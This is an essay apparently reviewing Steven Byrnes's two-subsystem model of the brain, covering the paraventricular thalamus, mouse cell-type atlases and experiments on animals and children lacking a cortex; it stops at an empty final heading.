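This signal differs from the teaching signal in Byrnes's model because it rises for both a reward and a missing reward, so it can't determine whether the predictor should raise or lower its output. It could, however, set the learning rate. For example, suppose a predictor's output is 0.8 and the teaching signal is 0 because no food has come. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output falls to 0.4, but with a rate of 0.05, it falls only to 0.76. A low rate would slow extinction and learning about rewards and punishments, as inhibiting the PVT did in the experiment. But PVT activity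 also closely follows wakefulness, so inhibiting it may have slowed all three by making the animals less alert.

Some PVT signals seem to favour learning about one kind of outcome. One group of PVT cells releases a small protein called neurotensin in the basolateral amygdala, and activating this projection in mice promotes learning about rewards. The PVT might therefore affect both how fast an animal learns and whether it comes to treat a cue as good or bad.

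More recent work suggests that the PVT becomes active early in learning. Seeger-Armbruster, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Paraventricular Nucleus of the Thalamus Neurons That Project to the Nucleus Accumbens*, examined male rats after their first session with a new cue for reward. Fos, a marker of recent activity, had increased in PVT cells that project to the accumbens, as earlier studies had found in well-trained rats. Such an early response would fit a signal that helps the rat learn to associate the cue with the reward, although Fos can't show whether the cells responded to the cue, the reward or the unfamiliar situation.

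The PVT's response to a missing reward shows that learned information affects it, since the animal must have learned to expect the reward, but doesn't show where that information comes in. The steering subsystem may already have compared a learned prediction with the event, as in Byrnes's model, and the PVT could just pass on the result. To show that the PVT does more than this, researchers needed to look at the signals it receives directly from the cortex.

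### Learned signals from the prefrontal cortex

In *Paraventricular thalamus projection neurons integrate cortical and hypothalamic signals for cue-reward processing*, Otis, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared these inputs in mice learning to expect sucrose after a cue. They imaged both the PVT cells that project to the accumbens and the fibres that reach the PVT from the prefrontal cortex and lateral hypothalamus. As the mice learned, many of the PVT cells became less active at the cue. The cortical and hypothalamic fibres had opposing patterns of activity, and the PVT cells' responses reflected both.

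The researchers also stimulated the prefrontal fibres during the cue, which made the mice less likely to seek the sucrose and worse at distinguishing its cue from another one. The effect outlasted the stimulation, and the PVT cells' responses to the cue also changed. In related experiments, manipulating PVT circuits immediately after the cue had no such lasting effect, which suggests that the PVT helps the animal use or maintain a learned association while the cue is present.

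Similar fibres, running from the prelimbic cortex to the PVT, affect how attractive a cue becomes. When a lever signals food, some rats approach and nibble the lever, as in Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment, while others go straight to the food tray. Activating these fibres makes the lever less attractive to the rats that usually nibble it. Cortical signals can therefore make a cue less attractive through the PVT, the same nucleus through which hunger makes it more attractive.

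Fear memories provide the strongest evidence that the PVT carries more than steering signals. McGinty and Otis review experiments in which animals heard a tone and received a shock. When experimenters used light to inhibit the prefrontal fibres to the PVT one to seven days later, the animals recalled the fear less well. Inhibiting the PVT's own fibres to the central amygdala had the same effect. The memory of the tone seems to travel from the cortex through the PVT to the amygdala, so here the PVT connects two parts of the learning subsystem.

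### Opposite effects and different cell types

The PVT might still contain a separate steering channel if some of its cells carried only bodily signals and others only learned ones. Experiments on the projection to the accumbens have given conflicting results, which suggests that there are several kinds of cell, or that their effect depends strongly on the situation. McGinty and Otis collected the following findings.

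| Change to the PVT–accumbens projection | Situation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated | Mouse free to choose where to stay | Avoids the place where stimulation occurs |
| Front part stimulated | Hungry rat with food in a bright, unfamiliar arena | Spends longer feeding in the exposed centre |
| Front part stimulated | Hungry rat with food in its home cage | No increase in feeding |
| Front part inhibited | Sucrose fails to arrive | Seeks it more |
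| Front part inhibited | Sucrose arrives as usual | No change |

A fixed command to eat or flee couldn't produce all of these effects. Either the experiments affected different cells, or the accumbens combines the PVT's signal with other information, such as whether the place is familiar. Experiments on the whole PVT are even harder to interpret, because damage to it increased eating in several studies but had no effect in others.

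For years, researchers explained some of these conflicts by linking the front of the nucleus to approach and reward, and the rear to avoidance and stress. The anatomy gives this division some support, because the two ends send most of their fibres to different parts of the accumbens, and the rear projects more strongly to the extended amygdala. The rear also has its own route for responding to stress. Beas, Wright and colleagues found in *The locus coeruleus drives disinhibition in the midline thalamus* that stress acts through the locus coeruleus to release cells there from inhibition.

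Genetic markers divide the cells somewhat differently. In mice, type I cells have the D2 dopamine receptor and are more common towards the rear of the nucleus. Type II cells lack the receptor, are more common towards the front, and can be identified by galanin, a small signalling protein. A cell's type predicts its cortical target better than its position does, because type I cells project to the prelimbic cortex and type II cells mainly to the infralimbic cortex, wherever they lie along the nucleus.

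The division into two types is probably too simple. *Molecular and spatial profiling of the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* (2023) measured which genes were active in individual mouse cells and found five subtypes. These subtypes form overlapping gradients, with no sharp boundary between front and rear. None of the genetic divisions is known to separate cells that carry bodily signals from cells that carry learned ones, and the cells that Otis and colleagues imaged responded to both kinds of input.

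A recent preprint also conflicts with a simple split of the PVT into a front for reward and a rear for threat. Gergues, Telian and colleagues (2026) report that the front sends a signal of an aversive state to the ventral subiculum, part of the hippocampus. In places that made the animals anxious, activity in this projection went together with avoidance, and cells in the subiculum distinguished more clearly between threat and safety. The projection thus changes how the subiculum represents the animal's surroundings, so a signal about the animal's state affects the learning subsystem as well as behavior.

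Some PVT cells also branch to more than one target. In a tracing study that McGinty and Otis cite, about 8% of the PVT cells that projected to the central amygdala also projected to the accumbens shell. Kirouac and others describe branching as much more widespread. The 8% may be too low, because a tracer injection covers only part of each target and the method counts only cells that pick up both tracers. If branching is common, the PVT can send one signal to several groups of predictors at once but can't always correct them separately.

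### Evidence from people

Brain imaging in people supports the two ends of the hunger route better than the middle. *Gating of visual processing by physiological need* (Burgess, Livneh and colleagues, 2017) reports that hunger consistently increases responses to pictures of food in the amygdala and in association cortex, which combines information from several sources. Livneh and colleagues found a similar change in mice. But an ordinary brain scan can't show whether the signal travelled through the PVT, and *The influence of the subcortex and brain stem on overeating* relies mainly on animal studies for the idea that the PVT links bodily need with the pleasure of food.

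The nucleus is small and its edges are hard to find in a scan. *A combined neuroanatomy, ex vivo imaging and immunohistochemistry defined MRI mask* (2025) mapped it using stained human tissue and scans of donated brains. The human PVT extended further back than existing atlases showed. It narrowed in the middle, but the researchers found no clear difference between its front and rear in the protein they stained for. They didn't test for all the genes that distinguish PVT cells in mice, so such a difference may exist. Until someone finds one, rodent results that depend on the front or rear of the PVT may not apply to people.

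### A steering channel with learned signals in it

The PVT carries steering signals to the learning subsystem. Activating hunger neurons in a fed mouse changed the cortex's response to a picture, and much of this effect passed through the PVT. But the PVT also combines bodily signals with learned ones, and in the fear experiments the information it carried came from the cortex. So the PVT is not a dedicated channel between the two subsystems, even if some of its connections work like one.

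Some of the mixing happens before the signal reaches the PVT. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* notes that AgRP neurons start to become less active before a mouse takes its first bite. Their output therefore depends on expected food as well as the body's current need. *Convergence of monosynaptic inputs from neurons in the brainstem and forebrain* traced direct forebrain inputs to the parabrachial cells that project to the PVT, so the signals from the brainstem aren't purely bodily either.

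Byrnes's model can accommodate this earlier mixing, because his innate circuits are supposed to mix signals. Prefrontal signals in the PVT are harder for the model to explain. They join the bodily signals after these have left the hypothalamus, and can continue to the accumbens and amygdala without passing through an innate circuit in the hypothalamus. Byrnes could reply that the PVT is itself partly an innate circuit, with a fixed rule for combining need and expectation. This would fit his treatment of the thalamus as mixed, but it would also mean that the steering side includes cells outside the hypothalamus and brainstem.

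Some evidence suggests that experience changes how the PVT combines its inputs. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* found that stimulating AgRP neurons lastingly weakened excitatory currents in PVT cells, despite the word "potentiation" in the title. Fasting increased the effect, while leptin and insulin, hormones that signal sufficient energy, reduced it. Mice that had searched for food in a training task developed a similar change. Destroying the AgRP neurons that project to the PVT, or inhibiting their fibres there, made mice worse at learning which places and surroundings were associated with food.

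If this weakening affects all of a PVT cell's excitatory inputs equally, it would adjust how strongly the cell responds during hunger, which an innate circuit could do. If it affects only the inputs that were active when the mouse found food, the PVT would store part of what the mouse had learned. The recordings pooled spontaneous currents from all of a cell's excitatory inputs, so they can't distinguish between the two.

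## Do cell types mark a boundary between the two parts?

In mice, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain more types of neuron than the cortex, although the cortex is much larger. Chen and Macosko argue that this contrast comes from the division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The atlases show that the two sets of regions are built differently. But some cell types occur on both sides of the proposed boundary, and having many cell types doesn't by itself show that a region supplies reward.

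### How an atlas defines a cell type

Nearly all cells in an animal carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it, so its RNA shows which genes are active. In single-cell RNA sequencing, researchers break up brain tissue and read the RNA of each cell separately. An algorithm then groups cells with similar RNA into clusters, and researchers treat each of the finest clusters as a probable cell type.

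Breaking up the tissue loses track of where each cell was. Spatial methods preserve those locations by measuring RNA in thin slices of intact brain. One of them, MERFISH, gives each kind of RNA a barcode and reads the barcodes through several rounds of fluorescent imaging, as *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* explains. Researchers can then match each cell in the slice to a cluster.

For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sequenced about 7 million mouse cells and kept the best 4 million. They sorted these into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters, each level nested in the one before. When they tested this sorting, an algorithm returned cells to their original groups with a median accuracy of 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters, so the broader groups are more reliable. They located the clusters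 in the brain with their own MERFISH images and with data from another laboratory. That laboratory's atlas, described in *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), covers more than 1,100 genes in about 8 million cells.

A second team, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), used cell nuclei, which survive the breaking up of tissue better than whole cells do. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, they kept splitting groups of nuclei until they could no longer find at least three marker genes to separate the resulting groups. They obtained 4,998 clusters, close to the other team's total, from about 4.4 million nuclei. In each atlas, at least 97% of the clusters consist of neurons.

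### Where the types are

Yao and colleagues also arranged related neurons into larger groups, whose sizes show where most of the types lie.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, including hippocampus | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory: cortex, striatum, septum and pallidum | 52 | 1,051 |
| Both kinds: hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
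| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin: midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one class of inhibitory neurons is counted twice, once with the striatum and pallidum and once with the hypothalamus.

Uneven sampling doesn't explain the pattern. Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex than from any other region, and the cortex has 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures, yet they found only a middling number of clusters there. The counts for the midbrain and hindbrain may even be too low, because many large neurons there died during the procedure. But the team also clustered the cells from these two regions more finely because the data were messy, which could have raised the counts.

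The midbrain and hindbrain have 2.8 times as many excitatory and modulatory clusters as the cortex has excitatory ones. The contrast also holds for subclasses, a coarser definition of a type, where the ratio is 2.2. Langlieb and colleagues likewise found the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the two parts of the hindbrain, the pons and medulla.

Evidence from primates is harder to compare. Siletti and colleagues sampled more than 100 places in three adult human brains and analysed over 3.3 million cells, according to *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*. They found great diversity and sorted the cells into 31 broad "super-clusters". This grouping is about as coarse as the 34 classes in the mouse, which is too coarse to show whether the human hypothalamus has more fine types than the human cortex. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals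 regional specialization of cellular identities* also describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as extremely varied, but it covered only small portions of each.

### Copying types or adding them

Chen and Macosko propose that the two subsystems grow in different ways. They plotted the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain against the number of neurons there. The relationship they have in mind is a power law:

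number of types = a × (number of neurons)^b

The exponent b determines how quickly the number of cell types grows as regions get larger. If b is 1, a region with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many types. To use two made-up values, it would have only 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and almost 16 times as many if b were 1.2. Chen and Macosko describe learning regions as sublinear (b below 1) and steering regions as superlinear (b above 1). They plot the two relationships as lines with different slopes but give no exponents in the text, so it is hard to judge how far either is from 1.

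Their learning group contains the neocortex, hippocampus, striatum, olfactory cortex, cerebellum and cortical subplate (deep cortical nuclei that include part of the amygdala). In their account, a general learning method can use the same few cell types for any content. An animal gains capacity by adding copies of the same circuit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network without rewriting its code. The human lineage could therefore double the size of its cortex in about 6 million years without the genome specifying many new kinds of neuron.

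The steering group contains the hypothalamus, pallidum and brainstem. Chen and Macosko compare these regions to a company's tax and compliance software, in which programmers have to write each rule separately. In swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla activates dozens of muscles in sequence, adjusting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. More copies of that circuit wouldn't help an animal control its temperature. Each new task needs its own circuit, and Chen and Macosko expect many of these circuits to need their own cell types.

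Yao and colleagues interpret a similar pattern differently. They also suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem serve survival and the cortex serves adaptation. But they think the cell types in the survival regions have changed little during evolution, while those in the cortex, striatum, thalamus and cerebellum have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko hold that evolution keeps adding cell types to the steering regions and has mostly enlarged the learning regions by replication. Atlases of a single species can't show which of these histories is correct.

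Chen and Macosko's preprint still appears not to have been peer reviewed. Sciety, a site that collects public reviews of preprints, listed none for it, and there seems to be no journal version. Their argument is not independent support for Byrnes, because they thank him for inspiring the idea of the subsystems and for helping with the writing. Chen and Macosko also both worked on Langlieb and colleagues' atlas.

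### What the exponents depend on

The exponent b depends on how anatomists divide the brain. Suppose a region consists of many equal nuclei. If each nucleus has its own cell types, doubling the number of nuclei doubles both the neurons and the types, so b is 1. If all the nuclei share the same types, doubling their number adds neurons but no types, so b is 0. A low exponent may therefore mean only that the parts of a region share their types.

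Cortical areas share many of their cell types. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in single areas of the cortex than in many nuclei of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. A small piece of cortex therefore contains many types, but the cortex as a whole has few for its size because its areas repeat them. This supports Chen and Macosko's claim about copying. It offers less support for a superlinear law in the steering regions, because separate nuclei with separate types would produce an exponent of only 1. An exponent above 1 requires larger regions to have fewer neurons per type, which can't continue indefinitely because each type needs enough cells to function.

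Chen and Macosko also chose the two groups before comparing their slopes, so fitting a line to each group can't show that the brain has two kinds of region rather than a continuous range. The thalamus would be a useful test because they put it in neither group. They list it with the hypothalamus among the most diverse parts of the brain, but Yao and colleagues found that the thalamus, like the cortex and cerebellum, has few types for its volume. If having few types for its volume marked a region as a learning region, the thalamus would qualify, but Byrnes has removed it from the learning subsystem.

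Some of the regions are mixtures. The cerebellum belongs to the learning part in both schemes, but Yao and colleagues found that neurons in its deep output nuclei resemble those of the medulla more than those of the cerebellar cortex. A boundary based on cell types might therefore run through the cerebellum.

The number of types also depends on the method. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* reports that the number of proposed types in one family of cortical inhibitory neurons doubled or tripled from one study to the next. A mouse atlas listed in *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* divides the whole brain into only 308 clusters. If a method changed all the counts by the same factor, only the constant a would change, not the exponents. The conclusion could be wrong only if a method splits some regions more finely than others.

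A stricter rule for what counts as a type would tend to merge types in the hypothalamus and brainstem first, because Yao and colleagues found that fewer genes separate the clusters there than in the cortex, thalamus or cerebellum. The smaller lead at the level of subclasses is consistent with this, although Chen and Macosko call the hypothalamic and brainstem types "highly discrete". Yao and colleagues also warn that some of their clusters may not be true types, and *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* notes that gene activity varies continuously even within the narrowest subtypes of human cortical neurons.

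The two large atlases agree on which regions are most diverse but disagree sharply on the number of clusters for particular kinds of neuron. Yao and colleagues count 67 clusters of dopamine neurons across the brain, and Langlieb and colleagues count 13. For neurons that release acetylcholine, the figures are 48 and 102. Some of the difference may come from the rules for deciding which transmitter a cell releases. Byrnes's model needs many separate teaching signals, and the atlases don't yet provide a reliable count of the dopamine types that could carry them.

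### What a large number of types can show

The retina shows that a structure can have many cell types without computing reward. Chen and Macosko describe it as having dozens of distinct neuron types in precise circuits, and many of these perform a specific computation, such as responding to upward motion. The retina is largely innate and highly specialised, but it has no drives and doesn't judge outcomes as good or bad. The circuit for swallowing doesn't need to judge outcomes either. The diversity of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem is therefore evidence of many specialised functions, only some of which may be reward functions.

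Stimulating particular cells gives better evidence for innate drives than counting cell types does, because it links some of the types to drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents caused thirst, itch or nausea. In people, electrodes in the midbrain or hypothalamus have produced despair and shame, though an electrode affects many kinds of cell at once.

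The small number of cell types in the cortex gives Byrnes's hypothesis some indirect support. Wiring an innate circuit precisely requires molecular labels that distinguish one target cell from another. If thousands of cortical neurons have nearly the same active genes, it would be hard for the genome to specify a different role for each. But gradual differences within a type could also act as labels. The atlases record gene activity in adult mice and don't measure the strength of connections, so they can't show whether the cortex starts out with useful connection strengths.

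Byrnes's own model also predicts many cell types in one part of the learning subsystem. Each of his visceral predictors learns what should trigger it, but each needs its own target and teaching signal, so the genome would have to encode differences between them. The amygdala, the septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens, where he places most of these predictors, could therefore have many cell types and still belong to the learning subsystem. Sorting regions by cell-type diversity would wrongly put such predictors in the steering subsystem.

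### The structures in between

The disagreement is greatest for a few structures between the cortex and the brainstem. The table compares the two placements of each structure with the relationships that Yao and colleagues found. "By implication" marks placements that Chen and Macosko don't state outright.

| Structure | Byrnes | Chen and Macosko | Related neurons in Yao and colleagues' atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
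| Pallidum | Mixed | Steering | Some shared with the striatum, others with the hypothalamus |
| Thalamus | Mixed | Neither | Excitatory neurons distinct; some inhibitory ones close to the hypothalamus |
| Amygdala | Mostly learning | Partly learning, by implication | Cortex for one part, hypothalamus for another |
| Lateral septum | Learning | Learning, by implication | A class of its own, near the striatum and pallidum |
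| Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis | Left open | Steering, by implication | Hypothalamus |
| Habenula | Steering | Steering, by implication | Thalamus |

Byrnes at first assigned the whole telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, to the learning subsystem. The anatomist Larry Swanson divides the telencephalon into cortex, striatum and pallidum. In a July 2024 correction recorded in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes called his original assignment too broad and took the pallidum out. He thinks the pallidum's placement depends on where one decides that a learning algorithm ends and its output begins, except for the parts that resemble the brainstem's arousal system. That question is reasonable for nuclei that pass on the striatum's output, but answering it requires knowing what those nuclei compute.

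Cell types don't clearly show which part the pallidum belongs to. Yao and colleagues found that many of its inhibitory neurons share classes with neurons in the striatum, while others share a class with neurons in the front of the hypothalamus. In the internal pallidum, one of the output nuclei of the loops, three clusters that release both glutamate and GABA form a subclass within the hypothalamic group. Chen and Macosko place the whole pallidum in the steering subsystem, which is a simpler picture than the molecular evidence suggests.

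Byrnes removed the thalamus in the same revision, because it does more than take part in the cortex's learning. Its neurons also fall into separate groups by cell type. The excitatory neurons form a small, distinctive group, while the inhibitory neurons of the reticular nucleus, a thin shell around the thalamus, resemble those of the zona incerta. Yao and colleagues suggest that these two sets of inhibitory neurons come from the same part of the embryo.

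For the lateral septum, Byrnes relies on the idea, which he credits mainly to Lennart Heimer, that an extended striatum develops from one embryonic structure. Medium spiny neurons seem to occur throughout it, and he expects all of it to run a similar learning algorithm. Yao and colleagues' results fit this only partly, because they place the septum's inhibitory neurons in the same broad group as the striatum's but in a separate class that probably comes from the embryonic septum. Chen and Macosko mention the septum's outputs as part of the learning circuits through which surroundings can trigger drug use.

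The habenula presents the opposite problem, because it apparently does steering work without having a very large number of cell types. Byrnes groups it with the brainstem and hypothalamus, and Chen and Macosko cite a habenular circuit for avoiding nicotine as one example of steering. But its excitatory neurons resemble those of the thalamus, and the habenula and thalamus together have only 148 excitatory clusters.

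The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis and the striatum-like part of the amygdala are the hardest cases. Langlieb and colleagues found especially high cell-type diversity in the bed nucleus. Standard atlases classify it as part of the pallidum, which would place it in Chen and Macosko's steering part. Byrnes leaves its position open, noting that anatomists disagree about where the extended amygdala belongs. He assigns the striatum-like part of the amygdala to the learning subsystem, but Yao and colleagues found that its neurons are highly similar to those in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, so closely related cell types lie on both sides of his boundary.

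This similarity may reflect a shared origin in the embryo more than a shared function. Related cells could still do different jobs if they received different inputs and teaching signals. Researchers could test this by following matched cell types in the amygdala and the preoptic area while a mouse learns that a new sound predicts food or danger. On Byrnes's account, the amygdala cells should come to respond to the sound through changes in their own synapses, while the preoptic cells should respond only to signals that other cells have learned to send. If the synapses of both changed in the same way, the boundary between them would have little basis in cell type or learning.

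## What remains without the cortex, and what can be triggered from below it?

Cats without a cortex can show rage, rats without a cortex play, and children born with almost no cortex smile and laugh. In mice, activating one small part of the hypothalamus starts an attack. These findings are good evidence that regions below the cortex can organise emotional behaviour, but weaker evidence that the steering subsystem can work without the learning subsystem. Most of these animals and children still had other parts of the learning subsystem.

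Removing a brain region tests whether other regions need it. Wiring diagrams and scans can't show this, because a diagram shows only which regions can influence each other and a scan shows only which are active together. If a behaviour survives the removal, the missing tissue wasn't necessary for it. If the behaviour disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the tissue may have produced the behaviour or may only have supplied something it depends on, such as touch. Stimulation tests whether activity in one place is enough to start a behaviour when the rest of the brain is working.

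The cases differ in how much of the learning subsystem was missing.

| Subjects | Tissue lost | Parts of the learning subsystem left |
|---|---|---|
| Cats in Philip Bard's experiments | Both cerebral hemispheres, including the striatum, and the front half of the diencephalon (the division containing the thalamus and hypothalamus) | Cerebellum |
| Rats that lost the cortex as newborns | Cortex | Striatum and cerebellum |
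| Children with hydranencephaly | Most of the cortex | Cerebellum, remnants of cortex and varying amounts of other tissue |
| Adults with insula damage | Insular cortex and some other areas | Most of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum |

### Rage in cats

In *The Mechanism of Emotional Disturbance of Bodily Functions* (1928), the physiologist Walter Cannon describes how he and a colleague removed the cortex from cats but left almost all the grey matter at the base of the brain. When the anaesthetic wore off, the restrained cats lashed their tails, snarled, clawed and tried to bite. Their hearts raced, their tail hair stood up, and their blood sugar rose to as much as five times normal. Cannon called this "sham rage" and assumed that an animal without a cortex could feel nothing.

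Bard then removed the cortex and varying amounts of the tissue below it. The cats still showed rage after he isolated both hemispheres, the striatum and the front half of the diencephalon. When he also removed the rear half, the spontaneous rage stopped. Cannon placed the centre for rage in the lower part of this rear half, which he called the subthalamus. Teaching material from Columbia University identifies the crucial area as the posterior hypothalamus.

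Bard's experiment gives the strongest support of all the removal experiments to the idea that the steering part can act alone. His cats had lost nearly everything that Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem except the cerebellum, yet they still showed rage, a coordinated response of the muscles and internal organs. The rage appeared too soon after surgery for the brain to have reorganised much.

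But the rage was poorly aimed. According to the Columbia material, harmless stimuli could trigger the rage, it ended quickly when the stimulus stopped, and the animals bit themselves. Cannon reports displays lasting two or three hours, perhaps because the restraints that provoked his cats stayed on. The poor aim is a little surprising on Byrnes's account, in which the steering subsystem has its own sensory processing, including a superior colliculus that can locate events. Either that processing isn't enough to direct an attack, or the surgery also damaged the pathways it depends on.

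Cannon found a similar separation in people. Some patients with damage to the fibres from the motor cortex can't move one side of the face at will, but both sides move when they laugh or weep. Patients with damage on one side of the thalamus can have the opposite problem: they move both sides at will, but their spontaneous smile is one-sided. The signals for voluntary and emotional expressions must therefore travel by partly separate routes. This doesn't show where the emotion begins, since people have to understand a joke before they laugh at it.

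Cannon also thought that the cortex could neither cause nor prevent changes in the internal organs, because nobody can raise their blood sugar at will. Dum and colleagues have since weakened this claim by tracing short chains of cells from the cortex to the adrenal medulla. The hypothalamus can produce the bodily side of rage without the cortex, but in an intact animal the cortex may contribute to it.

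### Play, mating and suckling in rats

When young rats wrestle, one often pins the other on its back. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and watched them play as juveniles. When two decorticate rats played together, they pinned each other about half as often as normal pairs did, and the pins were shorter. But they played just as vigorously, and in separate tests they did not differ from normal rats in how much they invited play. Pins were as frequent as usual when a decorticate rat played with a normal one.

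The loss of touch may explain much of the deficit. Removing only the parietal cortex, which includes areas for touch, reduced pins by 65%. Numbing the skin of the back made normal rats pin less, and rats without parietal cortex stopped pinning. Panksepp and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to reduced sensitivity and altered movement, and conclude that the motivation to play was essentially intact. In *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw point out that a pin occurs only when the rat under attack defends itself in particular ways, so the number of pins is a poor measure of how much a rat wants to play.

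Pellis, Pellis and Bell conclude in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* that subcortical mechanisms supply rats' motivation to play and the basic behaviour, while the cortex adjusts play to the animal's age and situation. They add that playing changes other parts of the cortex and refines social skills. This fits the two-subsystem model well, because an innate drive leads the young animal into situations from which its cortex learns.

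However, play also depends on the thalamus, which lies between the two parts. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp studied 54 juvenile rats and found that lesions of the parafascicular area of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73%, more than removing the whole cortex did in the 1994 experiments. Lesions of the dorsomedial thalamus reduced it by 33%. The parafascicular area also sends input to the striatum, so play may need the striatum even though it doesn't need the cortex. In the decorticate rats, the striatum and cerebellum could also have learned during the several weeks before testing.

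In mating, too, the movements remain intact but coordination with a partner is poorer. Female rats accept a male by arching their backs, a posture called lordosis. Carter, Witt and colleagues (1982), in *Neonatal Decortication and Adult Female Sexual Behavior*, found that females without a cortex still did this as adults. Whishaw and Kolb (1985), in *The Mating Movements of Male Decorticate Rats*, found that many of the males' movements were normal but that their success depended heavily on a normal female controlling the approaches. As with play, a normal partner can compensate for what the decorticate animal lacks, so tests with such partners may understate the cortex's importance.

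Suckling is a better test of innate content, since a newborn has had little time to learn. Byrnes cites a remark by Carter and colleagues that decorticate pups appear to suckle normally and grow into healthy adults. A reader objected that finding a nipple seems too complicated for the hypothalamus and brainstem. Newborn opossums, for instance, climb into the mother's pouch after less than two weeks of gestation. Byrnes replied that a pup might only have to follow a scent as it gets stronger and turn at random when it meets an obstacle. He calls the evidence suggestive, because removing the cortex leaves part of the learning subsystem in place.

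### Children born almost without a cortex

In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other damage before birth destroys most of the cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* (2007) reports that the children observed by the neuroscientist Björn Merker lacked roughly 80% of the brain. Merker spent a week with five families with children aged ten months to five years, recorded four hours of video, and read more than 26,000 messages in a parents' support group.

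*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reports that children with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of their cortex, turned towards sounds and striking sights, smiled and laughed with pleasure, and cried or arched their backs when they disliked something. When a familiar adult played with them, their smiles could build to giggles and then great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to start a favourite toy. All had severe motor disabilities, and many children with the condition have seizures or trouble regulating their temperature.

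In *Consciousness without cortex*, Aleman and Merker (2014) surveyed 108 caregivers to learn about more than a handful of children. About 90 caregivers answered each question.

| Question about the child | Caregivers answering yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% |
| Knows the immediate family? | 91% |
| Smiles? | 89% |
| Recognises certain voices? | 88% |
| Anticipates events? | 37% |
| Uses switches purposefully? | 31% |
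| Reaches for objects? | 26% |
| Uses any words meaningfully? | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 9% |

Emotional reactions and recognition were much more common than deliberate action, although the children's motor disabilities could account for part of the gap. Aleman and Merker point out that 91% of parents denied ever having seen their child touch a sore place, which would have been an easy and welcome thing to report. This is some evidence that the parents did not exaggerate what their children could do. It is less helpful for interpreting smiles, because a parent may be right that the child smiled but wrong about the reason.

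Voice recognition matters most for the two-subsystem model. No child is born knowing a grandmother's voice, so something in these brains had learned it. The learner could have been the striatum, amygdala or cerebellum rather than the cortex, but the survey couldn't account for how much of each child's brain was missing. Merker also mentions Thompson's work on a "general learning system" in rats, a set of structures where damage impairs performance on every one of a wide range of learning tests. The system includes the basal ganglia, but also the superior colliculus and parts of the lower brainstem. If learning takes place in those brainstem structures, Byrnes has drawn the boundary between learning and steering too high. They may instead supply the sensory input, alertness or teaching signals that learning elsewhere requires.

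Surviving cortex might also explain the children's abilities. Merker answers that these abilities don match the cortex that remains. The children generally hear well and see badly, even though remnants of visual cortex are common and remnants of auditory cortex are rare. Intact hearing pathways in the brainstem and damage to the optic nerves explain this better. I find the argument convincing for hearing, but less so for emotion. The tissue that sometimes survives includes the inner wall of the frontal lobe, which in monkeys sends more fibres to the hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey than any other region. Merker notes that these remnants may be scarred or disconnected, but the pattern of hearing and sight doesn't rule out that they contribute to emotion.

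The children's brains may also have developed differently because the cortex was missing. Adults who suddenly lose large areas of cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. Merker thinks this happens because the damage disrupts brainstem circuits that had come to rely on cortical input, and he sees no need to suppose that the children's brains reorganised. Even if he is right, the children show what a brainstem can do when it matures without a cortex. An adult brainstem that developed with a cortex might not be able to do the same.

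It is harder to tell whether the children feel anything. Merker argues that they do, partly because many have absence seizures, in which a child stares blankly and then "comes back". But becoming responsive again doesn't prove that the child is having experiences. The Brains Blog's *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* accepts that the children respond and express preferences, but notes that because they can't describe experiences, it is hard to tell whether they have any. It suggests checking whether they have something like REM sleep, the sleep phase most associated with vivid dreams. A positive result would be weak evidence of experience, because the brainstem generates much of REM sleep and could do so without any dream.

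Adults who lose part of the cortex can describe what they feel. In 2013, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described a man who still reported pain, pleasure and emotions after a viral infection destroyed his insular cortex on both sides. In 2016, Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a patient with extensive damage to both insulae, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala, who still found pain distressing. These cases count against the view that feelings depend on the insula's representation of the body.

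They are less informative about the cortex as a whole, because both patients kept most of it. The same is true of the 750 operations that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reviewed in 1954. Merker recounts that Penfield removed large pieces of cortex from awake patients, who stayed conscious and kept talking to him. Even if a person can do without any single area, they may still need some of the cortex. The question therefore remains open, because the patients who can report feelings have too much cortex left to settle it and the children with very little cortex can't report any.

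### Starting an attack from the hypothalamus

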